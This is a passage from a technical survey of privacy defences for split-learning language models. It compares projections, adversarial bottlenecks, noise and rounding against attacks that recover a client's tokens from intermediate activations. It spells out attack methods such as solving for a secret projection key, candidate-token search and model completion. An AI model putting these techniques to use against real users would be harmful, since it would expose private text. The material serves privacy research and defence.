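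To undo a secret projection from 768 dimensions to 64, the attacker has to find its 64 × 768 weights. Each known token provides 64 equations, so 768 tokens are enough for an exact solution if their activations span the space, and fewer should be enough for an approximate one. The attacker can then run the candidate search.

Changing the key forces the attacker to solve for the new one. On a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, Politis and Pappas recovered 61% to 65% of tokens when they used 1,024 known tokens to solve for the current key, but only 1% to 2% when they used an old key. For this defence to work, the client has to change the key before the attacker has enough known tokens to solve for it, and frequent changes slow the model down. Changing the key every 16 tokens cut the speed of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model from 7.6 tokens per second to 2.8.

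Zhang and Wang (2021), in *Matrix Sketching for Secure Collaborative Machine Learning*, had already used a new projection at every step as a defence, in a system where several clients train one model together. The server sends each client a random sketch of the model's weights and draws a new one after every update, to stop clients from working out one another's gradients from successive versions of the model. The server generates the sketches, and Zhang and Wang acknowledge that their method cannot protect against a malicious server.

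In split learning, redrawing a projection that the server knows would reveal more about the activations than keeping it fixed. If the client's layers are frozen, a fixed projection sends the same 64 numbers on every pass over the same text, while each new projection reveals 64 different combinations of the activation's 768 numbers. Twelve passes with new projections give the server 768 equations, enough to solve for the original activation exactly.

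## Does a learned compressor hide more than a random one?

In a test on LLaMA-2-7B, a learned compressor hid far less than a random one of the same width, because the directions that a model uses also identify the tokens. Training a compressor against an attacker lowers token recovery in some tests, but the model then usually predicts less well, and at moderate settings attackers still recover about half of the tokens.

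### Three ways to fit a compressor

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the simplest method. The client runs calibration text through its layers, subtracts the mean activation *m*, and finds the *k* perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. With those directions as the columns of a matrix *V*, the client sends

$$s = V^\top (h-m)$$

and the server rebuilds *m* + *Vs*. No other linear map to *k* numbers gives a smaller average squared error on the calibration text. A random projection from 768 numbers to 64 keeps about a twelfth of an activation's squared length. PCA keeps much more when the activations vary mostly in a few directions, as they generally do in trained language models.

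Unlike PCA, a bottleneck trained for the task takes into account how the server's layers use each direction. One matrix shrinks the activation to *k* numbers, a nonlinear function usually follows, and a second matrix restores the full width. The client trains both matrices to minimise the next-token loss after the server's layers. This objective doesn't penalise the bottleneck for keeping the tokens readable.

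An adversarial bottleneck adds an attacker to the training. Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, train a bottleneck *G* with an objective equivalent to

$$\min_{G}\left[(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{next}}(G) + \lambda\,\max_{\Psi}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{j}\ln q_\Psi(x_j\mid A_j)\right]$$

Here *A*ⱼ is the vector the client sends for token *x*ⱼ, *L*_next is the next-token loss, and *q*_Ψ is a classifier that guesses each token from its vector. The classifier maximises the probability it gives to the right tokens, and the bottleneck tries to lower that probability without raising the next-token loss too much. A privacy weight λ of 0 gives the task-trained bottleneck, and a weight of 1 ignores the model's quality. (Noorbakhsh and colleagues print one equation with the sign of the privacy term reversed, but their training algorithm uses the sign shown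 here.)

If the classifier were perfect, this would minimise the mutual information between the token and the vector, because

$$I(A_j;x_j) = H(x_j) + \max_{q}\;\mathbb{E}\ln q(x_j\mid A_j)$$

and the compressor cannot change *H*(*x*ⱼ), the entropy of the token. A real classifier falls short of the maximum, so its score gives only a lower bound on the leak, and a near-zero reading cannot certify privacy, as Politis and Pappas point out.

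### What the server needs to know

A language model may need any earlier token to predict a later one. If a medical note names a drug and repeats the name three sentences later, the server can predict the second mention only if the earlier activation identified the drug.

Noorbakhsh and colleagues state a general limit. Let *x* be the text so far, *A* everything the client sends about it, and *y* the next token. The client computes *A* from *x* alone, so

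$$I(A;y) \le I(A;x)$$

The server must receive at least as much information about the text as about the next token, but this lower bound is loose. A random projection raised GPT-2's cross-entropy by 3.0 to 3.4 nats, probably leaving it with little more than token frequencies to predict from. By that measure, a working model needs four or five bits per token from its context, while identifying a GPT-2 token takes up to 15.6 bits. A compressor could in principle merge near-synonyms and still support most predictions.

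### Removing a token or fooling one attacker

An adversarial bottleneck can raise the loss of the attacker it is trained against without discarding any information. For example, if it swapped the vectors of two tokens, that attacker would mistake each for the other until it had trained a little longer, but a new attacker would learn the swapped vectors from the start. A fair test therefore needs an attacker trained from scratch on the finished bottleneck's output.

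Noorbakhsh and colleagues showed the problem with residual adapters, which add a learned correction δ(*h*) to the activation instead of replacing it. Suppose that moving from one activation to another always changes the correction by less than *L* times the distance moved, with *L* below 1. Then

$$\lVert (h_1+\delta(h_1)) - (h_2+\delta(h_2)) \rVert \ge (1-L)\,\lVert h_1-h_2\rVert$$

and two different activations can never end up at the same point. The attacker that trained alongside these adapters fell to about 50% token accuracy. A fresh attacker recovered more than 85% of the tokens from the same activations.

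Their proposed defence therefore replaces the activation. After each of the client's first four layers, an adapter computes

$$G(h) = \mathrm{LN}\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{GELU}(\mathrm{LN}(W_{\text{down}}\,h))\big)$$

where LN is layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size, and GELU is a common nonlinear function. The model's own layers stay frozen. *W*_down reduces LLaMA-2-7B's 4,096 numbers to 256, 512 or 1,024.

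Noorbakhsh and colleagues argue that the width limits the leak, and derive a ceiling on token accuracy of (*I* + 1)/log₂|*V*|, where *I* is the information in bits about the token and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. LLaMA-2 has 32,000 tokens, so the ceiling drops below 100% only when *I* is under 14 bits. But 256 numbers of 16 bits can carry 4,096 bits, by the same counting argument that applies to random projections. The width guarantees no protection at these sizes, so any protection has to come from the adversarial training.

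### The defence-aware attack on GPT-2

Politis and Pappas tested PCA and adversarial bottlenecks on GPT-2 against an attacker who knew the compressor. Like ActInv, the attack adjusts guessed embeddings until they reproduce what the client sent, but it runs the guesses through the true compressor as well as a copy of the client's layers. The attack takes 128 optimisation steps.

They cut the model at each of its eleven internal boundaries and compressed the 768 numbers to 64, 128 or 256. Their bottleneck began as the PCA projection, and they added a small correction trained to defeat probes that try to read the tokens. In the frozen version, they trained the bottleneck beforehand and held it fixed while the client fine-tuned. The attacker had the public copy and read training traffic. In the co-trained version, the bottleneck kept training with the client, and the attacker had the trained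 copy and read inference traffic. The table gives token recovery in per cent, averaged over the three widths and three random seeds.

| Cut after layer | PCA | Bottleneck, frozen | Bottleneck, co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2 | 60.4 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 66.9 | 68.6 | 67.7 |
| 3 | 58.3 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 57.4 | 60.2 |
| 5 | 55.9 | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| 6 | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.1 |
| 7 | 48.9 | 49.7 | 48.0 |
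| 8 | 41.7 | 42.1 | 41.1 |
| 9 | 38.8 | 38.0 | 38.2 |
| 10 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 30.3 |
| 11 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 23.5 |

Training against probes did not improve privacy. The frozen bottleneck leaked slightly more than plain PCA at nine of the eleven depths, and where it leaked less, the difference was under one point. The inequality for residual adapters suggests why. A small correction on top of a projection can move the sketches, which may be enough to make the probes it was trained against less accurate, but it cannot easily make two sketches coincide. The co-trained bottleneck did no better, though its attacker also had more information.

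Compression may explain little of the fall in recovery with depth. There are no results for this attack on undefended activations to compare with, and Dong and colleagues found that the same kind of optimisation fails at deep cuts even on clean activations. An attacker who ran every candidate token through the layers and the compressor would probably do better, so these figures are best read as lower bounds on recovery. Because they are averaged over the widths, we also can't tell from them whether 64 numbers protected the text any better than 256.

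Politis and Pappas report no cross-entropy or perplexity alongside these recovery rates, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-2 remained usable with any of the compressors. This omission matters most at a width of 64.

### Learned and random maps on LLaMA-2

Noorbakhsh and colleagues measured recovery and quality on LLaMA-2-7B, with the first four layers on the client. Their texts were airline reviews, medical text and cases from the European Court of Human Rights, cut to at most 32 tokens. The attacker was a classifier with about 181 million parameters, trained from scratch on the protected activations. It labelled each activation independently of its neighbours.

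The next table compares defences under this attack. It shows the rise in cross-entropy in nats, calculated from the published perplexities. The noise goes into the output of every client layer. The adapter row uses the fresh attacker's results because the paper's own comparison uses the attacker trained alongside the adapters, which scored lower (about 51% on all three texts). This row comes from a separate set of runs, and its rise in cross-entropy is relative to the undefended model in those runs.

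| Defence | Reviews, recovery (%) | Cost | Medical, recovery (%) | Cost | Legal, recovery (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4 | 0 | 85.1 | 0 | 94.7 | 0 |
| PCA, 512 numbers | 88.0 | 0.08 | 84.2 | 0.17 | 94.6 | 0.07 |
| PCA, 256 numbers | 87.2 | 0.35 | 82.6 | 0.43 | 94.6 | 0.19 |
| Random projection, 256 numbers | 8.2 | 4.82 | 12.6 | 5.71 | 17.9 | 4.98 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | 76.4 | 0.34 | 68.7 | 0.21 | 89.4 | 0.21 |
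| Laplace noise, scale 0.1 | 64.9 | 0.83 | 61.1 | 0.60 | 85.8 | 0.55 |
| Adapters, 256 numbers, λ = 0.5 | 63.4 | 0.98 | 53.7 | 0.84 | 53.8 | 0.42 |

PCA discarded fifteen-sixteenths of the numbers but lowered recovery by at most 2.5 points. The information it kept also preserved most of the model's quality. The random projection cut recovery to between 8% and 18%, but it raised the loss by about 5 nats, which leaves a model that no client would use. This was a harder test of random projection than the one on GPT-2 because the classifier trained on the projected activations, but it still involved no search over candidate tokens.

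The adapters did best on legal text, where they reduced recovery by 43 points and increased loss by 0.42 nats. Neither kind of noise came close. But on airline reviews, Laplace noise gave almost the same recovery as the adapters with a slightly smaller increase in loss. On medical text, the adapters reduced recovery by seven points more than Laplace noise but increased loss by a quarter of a nat more.

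### Width and the privacy weight

In the main results for LLaMA-2-7B, the fresh classifier's recovery hardly depended on adapter width. The table gives recovery in per cent at λ = 0.5, with perplexity in brackets.

| Text | No defence | 256 numbers | 512 numbers | 1,024 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92.4 (33.7) | 63.4 (90.1) | 62.5 (86.7) | 58.7 (84.3) |
| Medical | 88.7 (25.9) | 53.7 (60.1) | 54.9 (54.7) | 55.6 (53.3) |
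| Legal | 96.7 (7.8) | 53.8 (11.9) | 54.0 (10.7) | 55.7 (10.0) |

Making the bottleneck four times wider raised recovery by about two points on medical and legal text and lowered it by nearly five on reviews. The fresh attacker's figures only weakly support Noorbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that a wider bottleneck leaks more. They fit the counting argument better, since even the narrowest bottleneck has ample room for a token.

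The privacy weight had a much larger effect. On medical text at a width of 256, recovery fell from 83.5% at λ = 0.1 to 53.7% at 0.5 and 34.8% at 0.9. Perplexity rose from 34.1 to 60.1 and then to 82.6, which is more than three times that of the undefended model.

The increase in perplexity also varied between models. On Mistral-7B with λ = 0.5, recovery on medical text fell from 87.1% to 60.8% at a width of 256 and to 52.6% at 1,024, while perplexity stayed within a point of the undefended 29.4. On legal text, the same model's perplexity more than doubled. On LLaMA-2-13B at a width of 256, recovery fell to about 42% on all three texts, and perplexity rose by between 59% and 155%.

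The attacker trained alongside the adapters often understated the leak. On medical text, at λ = 0.9 and a width of 256, it recovered 12.5% of tokens, while the fresh attacker recovered 34.8%. In other cases the fresh attacker did worse, such as on airline reviews at λ = 0.9 and a width of 1,024, where it recovered 32.4% and the attacker trained alongside the adapters recovered 49.7%. A fresh attacker with enough data and training time should be able to match the other, so some of the fresh attackers had probably not finished learning. An optimisation attack that searches for embeddings to match the activations generally scored a few points below the classifier.

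Adversarial training looks much more effective in these results than on GPT-2, where it gained nothing. Part of the difference may be real, because the GPT-2 bottleneck could only make a small correction to a PCA projection, while the LLaMA-2 adapters rebuilt the activation from scratch four times and had more freedom to discard tokens. The adapters also worsened perplexity, and the effect of the GPT-2 bottlenecks on perplexity is unknown.

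The attacks differ too. The classifier on LLaMA-2 reads one position at a time, so it can't use neighbouring words to resolve an ambiguous one. An attacker who holds the adapter weights, as the paper's threat model allows, could run the same candidate search that threatens a random projection. Because the adapters are deterministic, a wrong token would match exactly only if training had given it the same vector as the right one. Noorbakhsh and colleagues did not run this search, so the 54% recovery rate measures only how well a classifier reads the adapters' output, and a search might recover more tokens.

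### Which tokens survive

Noorbakhsh and colleagues also counted common and sensitive tokens separately. Common tokens are the 118 most frequent stop words, punctuation marks and structural words, and all others count as sensitive. On LLaMA-2-7B at a width of 512, accuracy on common tokens stayed between 88% and 99%. On sensitive tokens it fell from 85–89% at λ = 0.1 to 54–58% at λ = 0.9. Recovery of named entities also fell, as did BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share.

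They attribute the gap to capacity. Telling rare words apart takes more bits, so a narrow bottleneck loses them first. But more than half of the sensitive tokens were still recovered at the strongest setting. These figures also can't come from the same measurements as the main results. Accuracy over all tokens must lie between the accuracies on the two groups, so it should be above half too, but no attack in the main results exceeded 45% at this width and privacy weight.

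Token accuracy can also overstate the protection. In one example, the attacker reconstructed a question about patients with gangrene as one about individuals with gangrene. The paper counts both "patients" and "gangrene" as protected, the second because it lost its capital letter. Other reconstructions did lose the private facts. From a court case about an applicant born in 1931 and living in Milan, the attacker recovered neither the year nor the city.

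On a small edge computer, the adapters added 5.6% to 8.4% to the response time. As described, the adapters save no bandwidth, because the client expands the sketch of 256 numbers to full width before sending it. The client could instead send the sketch and let the server expand it, and a server that already knows the adapter weights would learn nothing more.

### Noise inside the bottleneck

The mutual-information defence, or MID, works on an upper bound on the leak. It comes from earlier work on federated learning, and VFLAIR-LLM, an open-source benchmark for split language models, includes it. (The fixed random projection that Politis and Pappas tested on GPT-2 was a stand-in for MID that learned nothing.) *From Prompts to Responses* describes a version in which a small network turns each activation *h* into two vectors, μ and σ, and draws

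$$z = \mu + \sigma\odot n,\qquad n\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$$

where ⊙ multiplies the vectors number by number. A second small network turns *z* into the vector that goes to the server. That vector depends on *h* only through *z*, so it can't carry more information about the text than *z* does, and

$$I(h;z) \le \mathbb{E}\left[\frac12\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-\ln\sigma_i^2-1\right)\right]$$

The right side measures how far *z* is from standard Gaussian noise, and it is zero when every μ is 0 and every σ is 1. Training minimises the task loss plus α times this quantity.

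This is a true ceiling, unlike a classifier's score, but it limits an attacker only when it is small. Identifying one token in Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 takes at most 11.8 nats. If *z* has 4,096 numbers, each with σ near 1, the sum drops to 11.8 only when a typical μ is about 0.08, a thirteenth of σ. The main experiments set α to 0.0001, so a ceiling of 1,000 nats would add only 0.1 to the training loss. The published results are attack scores and quality scores, which do not show how low the ceiling went.

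The experiments tested MID with Llama3.2-3B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on financial, medical and general questions. The PIDI attack starts from a trained inverter's guess and then optimises the embeddings in short patches. Without a defence, its BLEU score on the prompts was between 0.84 and 1.00, where 1 is a perfect match. With MID, the score was at most 0.05 in all nine combinations of model and question type. BiSR, the attack of Chen and colleagues, did no better against MID, although this version ran without gradients.

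The researchers scored the model's answers with METEOR, which compares them with reference answers. MID lowered this score by 4% to 13% in seven of the nine cases, lowered it by a third in one, and raised it slightly in the other. Without the defence, the score was only about 0.2 in six of the nine cases, so it had little room to fall even if MID made the answers worse.

Neither attack accounted for the bottleneck. PIDI adjusts its guess until the public copy of the client's layers reproduces the vectors received, but those vectors have passed through two extra networks that the attacker does not have. PIDI therefore compares vectors in different coordinates, the same problem as with the random projection on GPT-2. MID's noise may well hide tokens, but a score of 0.05 from an attack that ignores the bottleneck can't show how many.

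The server may also be able to learn the bottleneck from the client's replies. These experiments use two cuts. At the second, the server can recover the reply by feeding its own output into the public copy of the client's last layers, an attack called model completion. With MID in place, this attack recovered replies to the financial questions with a BLEU of 0.79 to 0.87. The server otherwise has no known tokens in the two-cut arrangement, but it could use the recovered replies and their protected vectors to train an inverter for the prompt. The researchers did not test this combination.

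ADMI, the proposed defence, makes model completion harder by adding a penalty that pushes the client's last layers away from the public weights. Model completion then recovered nothing from the financial replies, though it still reached 0.76 on the general questions with Qwen2.5-7B. ADMI also passes the unprotected activation through a small adapter that stays on the client, which helps restore what the noise removed. Part of its answer quality therefore comes from the client's own computation, and generating text is 18% to 25% slower.

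## What is gained by compressing and adding noise together?

Compressing an activation before adding noise can make the noise less harmful to the model, but only if the client fits the compression map to the activations. Compression does not make the tokens harder to recover for an attacker who knows the map. Two published systems that combine compression with noise keep token recovery low, but their tests only partly separate the effects of the two.

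### Project first, or add noise first?

Let *R* be a map from *d* numbers to *k* whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. If the client adds noise *n* to an activation *h* and then projects, it sends

$$R^\top(h+n) = R^\top h + R^\top n$$

The remaining noise, *R*ᵀ*n*, is Gaussian with covariance σ²*R*ᵀ*R*, which is σ² times the identity matrix. It consists of *k* independent values with standard deviation σ, exactly as if the client had projected first and then added noise to the *k* numbers. Neither the server nor an attacker can tell which the client did. (The two orders do differ if the columns are not perpendicular or if the compressor is nonlinear.)

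The client could also send all *d* noisy numbers and let the server project them. In every case, the squared length of the noise falls from about *d*σ² to *k*σ², which is a twelvefold reduction when going from 768 numbers to 64.

To reduce σ itself, the client has to clip after projecting. If it clips only the original activation to length *C*, an activation that lies in the projected subspace keeps its full length, so the sensitivity is still 2*C* and the guarantee requires as much noise per number as before. A random projection from 768 numbers to 64 shortens a typical activation of length *C* to about 0.29*C*. If the client clips the projected activation to that length, the sensitivity falls to 0.58*C*, and σ can fall in proportion without changing ε.

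### A random map and a fitted map, from 768 numbers to 64

Suppose a map keeps a fraction *q* of an activation's squared length. The client clips the sketch to √*q* times *C*, reduces σ by the same factor, and sends the result. The server then maps the sketch back to 768 numbers. The cosine similarity between the server's vector and the true activation is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{q}{1+k\sigma^2/C^2}}$$

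where σ is the noise scale before the reduction. A random map keeps *q* = 64/768, or one twelfth. The table compares it with a fitted map that keeps 90%, using σ = 0.35*C*. The last column gives the distance between two perpendicular activations, divided by the noise scale, which determines how often a nearest-token attacker succeeds.

| What the client sends | Length of the signal | Length of the noise | Cosine with the true activation | Distance between rivals, in noise scales |
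|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 numbers | 1.00*C* | 9.7*C* | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| Random map to 64 | 0.29*C* | 0.8*C* | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| Fitted map to 64 | 0.95*C* | 2.7*C* | 0.32 | 4.0 |
| All 768 numbers, and the server applies the fitted map | 0.95*C* | 2.8*C* | 0.30 | 4.0 |

The random map does not help the server recover the activation. The noise is smaller, but the signal has shrunk too, and the cosine is slightly lower than without the map (0.097 against 0.103). *Fast Optimal Locally Private Mean Estimation via Random Projections* (Asi, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a different task, in which a server averages vectors that many people have each made private. Its method projects each vector at random, rescales it and then applies a private mechanism. The error almost equals the lowest possible at full width, so the projection saves communication and computing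 time but does not improve accuracy.

The fitted map triples the cosine similarity, but the server can get nearly all of this gain if it applies the map to the 768 noisy numbers. Compressing on the client therefore mostly saves bandwidth.

An attacker who runs candidate tokens through the client's layers and the map does equally well in all four rows, because noise perpendicular to the line between two candidates does not affect this attacker. A weaker attacker, such as one who fits a linear map to the whole noisy vector, may gain from the fitted projection as the server does.

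The benefit of the fitted map is therefore limited to better model quality at the same risk from a candidate search. A client could do better with a map that removed token differences the server does not need. PCA does not do this, since on LLaMA-2 it left token recovery almost unchanged.

### Private sketches with a public map

The idea of projecting and then adding noise is older than split language models. Kenthapadi, Mironov and colleagues (2012), in *Privacy via the Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform*, considered a company that wants to publish a sketch of each user's profile so that others can find similar users. A profile is a list of *d* yes-or-no attributes. The company projects each profile to *k* numbers, adds Gaussian noise, and publishes the noisy sketches along with the projection matrix. The guarantee holds if

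$$\sigma \ge w\,\frac{\sqrt{2\left(\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}+\varepsilon\right)}}{\varepsilon}$$

where *w* is the length of the matrix's longest row, the furthest that one attribute can move the sketch. For random matrices scaled to preserve distances, *w* is close to 1 at any reasonable width, so σ does not depend on *k*. With *w* = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is 4.86. *Differential Privacy with Random Projections and Sign Random Projections* (2023) replaces this formula with the exact condition of Balle and Wang, which lowers σ to 3.73.

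This guarantee protects a single attribute, but changing a token can change all 768 numbers of its activation. A random matrix of this kind that maps 768 numbers to 64 stretches some directions by a factor of about 4.5. A client that set its noise from *w* alone would therefore underestimate the sensitivity, so it also needs to clip the sketches.

Kenthapadi and colleagues also worked out how accurately someone can estimate the distance *D* between two users from their noisy sketches. After correcting for the average effect of the noise, the estimate of *D*² has a variance of

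$$\frac{2D^4}{k} + 8\sigma^2D^2 + 8\sigma^4k$$

The first term is the projection error, which shrinks as the sketch gets wider. The last term is the noise error, which grows with width. The variance is lowest at width *k* = *D*²/(2σ²). For perpendicular activations of length *C*, with sketches scaled to preserve distances, the best width is 51 at σ = 0.14*C*, 8 at σ = 0.35*C* and 1 at σ = *C*.

Here a random projection does help, because the server needs only distances, not the activations. At σ = 0.35*C*, the standard deviation of the estimated squared distance is 9.7*C*² with all 768 numbers, 3.1*C*² with 64 and 2.0*C*² with 8. But the true squared distance is only 2*C*², so even the best width gives a very poor estimate.

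An attention layer faces the same difficulty because it compares noisy activations with one another, whereas an attacker has the much easier task of comparing one noisy activation with clean candidates.

### When the secrecy of the map provides the privacy

Blocki, Blum and colleagues (2012) proved in *The Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transform Itself Preserves Differential Privacy* that a projection can be private without added noise if the matrix is secret. Suppose the client multiplies each activation by a new secret matrix of independent standard Gaussian values and sends the result. Each number sent is then a Gaussian value with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the activation's length, so the message depends on the activation only through its length. If the client scales every activation to the same length, the server learns nothing about the token, but it also receives no information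 it could use in its computation.

If the client uses the same secret matrix for a whole passage, the sketches also reveal the angles between activations. The theorem of Blocki and colleagues covers this case only if the singular values of the data matrix are all large and the change to be hidden is a rank-one matrix (every row a multiple of a single row) of bounded size. For a sketch of 64 numbers at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, their constants require every singular value to be at least 8,200 times the size of the change.

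Activations are far from meeting this condition. In a matrix with one column for each token, the smallest singular value is at most *C*, because it can't exceed the length of any column. Replacing one token can move its activation by 2*C*, so the condition fails by a factor of more than 16,000. Replacing an early token also changes the later activations, and the combined change is generally not of rank one.

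Better constants would not solve the problem. Two positions with identical activations have identical sketches under any matrix, and if one activation then changes, the sketches almost surely differ. Blocki and colleagues give a similar example with graphs, in which adding one edge turns an output that is always zero into one that is never zero.

Adding noise covers these weak directions. *The Gaussian Mixing Mechanism* (2025) multiplies a table of data by a random Gaussian matrix and then adds Gaussian noise, which gives a stronger privacy guarantee than the noise alone. *The Fast Mixing Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) develops a faster version. It builds on an analysis that counts each row of the random matrix as a separate release, so the bound on the privacy loss grows in proportion to the number of rows.

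Split learning can't easily use this extra protection. These methods blend the rows of a table, which in split learning would be the activations of different tokens, but the server needs a separate vector at each position. As with a secret rotation, a server that runs ordinary layers must also have the matrix, so only the added noise protects the text.

### Conditions that training breaks

Kenthapadi and colleagues publish each sketch only once, but fine-tuning sends the activations for the same passage on every pass. Compression does not slow the loss of privacy as releases accumulate, because the bound depends on 2*C*/σ and the number of releases but not on the width. With σ = 0.35*C*, ε rises from about 40 for one activation to about 1,800 for a 32-token passage sent three times.

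Unlike a random map, a map fitted to the client's private text reveals something about that text, so the privacy calculation has to include this leakage. The client can avoid the problem by fitting both the map and the clipping length on public text.

### A learned projection with random rounding

Gu and colleagues built an inference system called DEL that combines a learned projection with a form of rounding that also acts as noise. The client runs only the embedding layer. A small encoder then reduces each embedding to one thirty-second of its width, from 4,096 numbers to 128 for Llama3-8B. A decoder on the server restores the full width. The server trains the encoder and decoder on C4, a public collection of web pages, to predict the next token.

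The client limits each compressed number *v* to the range from −*c* to *c*, with *c* = 0.05. It then chooses a larger bound *A* and draws a whole number

$$K \sim \text{Binomial}\left(2^n-1,\ \frac{A+v}{2A}\right)$$

which takes *n* bits to send. The server reads it as *A*(2*K*/(2ⁿ − 1) − 1), which equals *v* on average. With one bit and *A* = 0.5, for example, the client sends a 1 with probability 0.55 if *v* is 0.05 and 0.45 if *v* is −0.05. A single message therefore says very little about *v*.

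Gu and colleagues proved that this random rounding gives nearly the same privacy and about the same error as Gaussian noise with variance (*A*² − *c*²)/(2ⁿ − 1). It therefore reduces the traffic with little change in privacy or error. At four bits per number, 1,024 tokens would take 64 kilobytes, compared with more than 16 megabytes for the original embeddings.

They also varied the width of the compressed vector while keeping the formal guarantee fixed. The table gives perplexity for Llama3-8B on WikiText-2. The columns show μ = 2*C*/σ, where smaller values mean more privacy.

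| Width | μ = 20 | μ = 36 | μ = 52 | μ = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 116.0 | 40.8 | 26.7 | 24.1 |
| 128 | 195.8 | 39.4 | 16.8 | 13.3 |
| 512 | 327.8 | 157.7 | 58.5 | 37.8 |
| 4,096 (no compression) | 426.2 | 407.5 | 303.9 | 262.1 |

At μ = 52, compressing to 128 numbers lowered the cross-entropy by 2.9 nats compared with full width. The narrowest vector worked best under the strongest privacy, as the distance formula suggests. But all of these guarantees are weak, because μ = 20 corresponds to an ε of about 280 for one token, and μ = 60 to more than 2,000.

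Some of this gain probably comes from how the client clips. It limits each number separately, so the maximum length of the activation vector grows with the square root of the width, and so does σ. At μ = 52, the noise has a length of about 0.25 at a width of 128 and 7.9 at full width. If the client clipped the whole vector to a fixed length, σ would not depend on the width, and the full-width model would receive less noise. Token recovery can also differ between widths at the same μ, and Gu and colleagues do not report it for each width.

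The comparison at equal token recovery is better evidence. When the attack recovered the same share of tokens, Qwen2.5-7B had lower perplexity with DEL than with Gaussian noise added directly to the embeddings. The attack picks the vocabulary entry most similar to the noisy embedding. Because the server trains the encoder, an attacker could also run the whole vocabulary through it and compare the results with the compressed vectors, which might recover more tokens.

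The largest improvement came from a soft prompt, rather than from the compression or the noise. The soft prompt is 100 trained vectors that the server places in front of the text. The server trains them with the noise switched on, so they help the frozen model cope with noisy input. At μ = 52, perplexity was 2,739 without the soft prompt and 16.8 with it, a difference of 5.1 nats in log perplexity. Like other post-processing, the soft prompt does not weaken privacy.

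Text quality was still modest under strong protection. Gu and colleagues scored generated text by how close its meaning was to the original continuation. On WikiText-2, Llama3-8B scored 0.773 without protection. With DEL, it scored 0.562, 0.720 and 0.783 when the attack recovered 2%, 10% and 20% of tokens. The last score exceeds the unprotected one probably because the soft prompt was tuned to WikiText-2. With a soft prompt trained on public web text, the scores at the same recovery rates were 0.514, 0.642 and 0.756.

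OPT-1.3B is small enough for many clients to run themselves, and it scored 0.695 on the same test with nothing sent to a server. A client that wanted recovery as low as 2% would have done better with this model. At 10% recovery, DEL did better only when the server had training data similar to the client's text.

### Four-bit rounding on GPT-2 and Qwen3

Ordinary rounding is deterministic, so it provides no differential privacy. In their experiments on how much gradients add to leakage, Politis and Pappas also tested two defences based on rounding. One rounds the activations and gradients to 8 bits. The other rounds them to 4 bits, clips the gradients and adds Gaussian noise to the gradients. Neither defence adds noise to the activations, so rounding is the only protection the activations have.

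The server trained two, four or six consecutive GPT-2 layers, starting at one of the first four layers. The attacker used the linear map without the beam search. The table gives results for four server layers, averaged over eight seeds. Cost is the rise in held-out cross-entropy compared with a model that the client trained alone.

| First layer the server trains (counting from 0) | 8-bit, cost (nats) | 8-bit, excess (points) | 4-bit, cost (nats) | 4-bit, excess (points) |
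|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 91.6 | 4.52 | −0.4 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 92.3 | 4.25 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 69.2 | 4.51 | −2.8 |
| 3 | 4.07 | 1.7 | 4.36 | −2.8 |

The 4-bit defence stopped the attack, but it raised cross-entropy by 4.1 to 5.1 nats across all run lengths, which makes perplexity at least 60 times higher. At the first two positions, rounding to 8 bits raised cross-entropy much less but gave almost no protection. When the server's run began at layer 3, the 8-bit version also stopped the attack, but it raised cross-entropy about as much as the 4-bit version did.

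A few very large numbers in the activations could explain this pattern. If the client scales its rounding to the largest number in a passage, 4-bit rounding turns everything below about 1/14 of that number into zero, and 8-bit rounding everything below about 1/250. If the largest numbers grow from layer to layer, even 8-bit rounding eventually erases most of the activation. The model and the attacker would then lose the same information, which fits the results.

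The experiment tested no setting between the two defences, so it does not show whether an intermediate setting would protect the text with acceptable drawbacks. The defences differ in rounding, clipping and gradient noise all at once. The attack also did not account for the rounding.

Politis and Pappas repeated the experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, but report only how strongly the results depended on where the server's layers began. Under the 4-bit defence, the starting layer explained at least 90% of the variation in cost and in leakage that remained after accounting for the length of the run. On GPT-2, it explained only 21% of the remaining variation in leakage. The protection on Qwen3 may therefore have been uneven, but we can't say how much text leaked without recovery rates for each starting layer.

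### The two-node Qwen3 system

In *Privacy Failure in Split-LLM Training, The Returned Gradient Nullifies the Decoys*, Politis and Pappas (2026) examine a system that combines compression and noise in a more elaborate way. The system splits Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers and activations 1,024 numbers wide, between a trusted client and an untrusted server. In the main version, the server runs eleven layers from the middle of the model.

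The client protects each activation in several steps:

- A private encoder, trained against attackers, compresses it to 64 numbers.
- The client clips the result to *C* = 1 and adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.35*C*.
- It multiplies the result by a secret rotation and shuffles the order, both new for each request.
- It mixes 48 decoy rows, taken from earlier training text, among the 32 real ones.

The vectors that the server returns also receive clipping and noise. Politis and Pappas call the resulting ε vacuous.

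They tested the activations by training a four-layer transformer for 50 epochs to identify the token that produced each row. They measured the excess from the upper confidence limit, as in their GPT-2 tests.

| Activations | Upper limit of recovery (%) | Guessing baseline (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence, 1,024 numbers | 28.54 | 4.35 | 24.19 |
| Full defence, 64 numbers | 5.56 | 5.27 | 0.29 |
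| Full defence, 1,024 numbers | 5.56 | 5.29 | 0.27 |

With the defence on, the attacker did no better than guessing. But the attacker was weak, since it recovered at most 29% of tokens from undefended activations, while the beam search on GPT-2 recovered 94%. Politis and Pappas also chose the best epoch on the same text they used to score the attack, so the 24-point figure shows that the attack can detect a leak but is not a precise estimate of its size.

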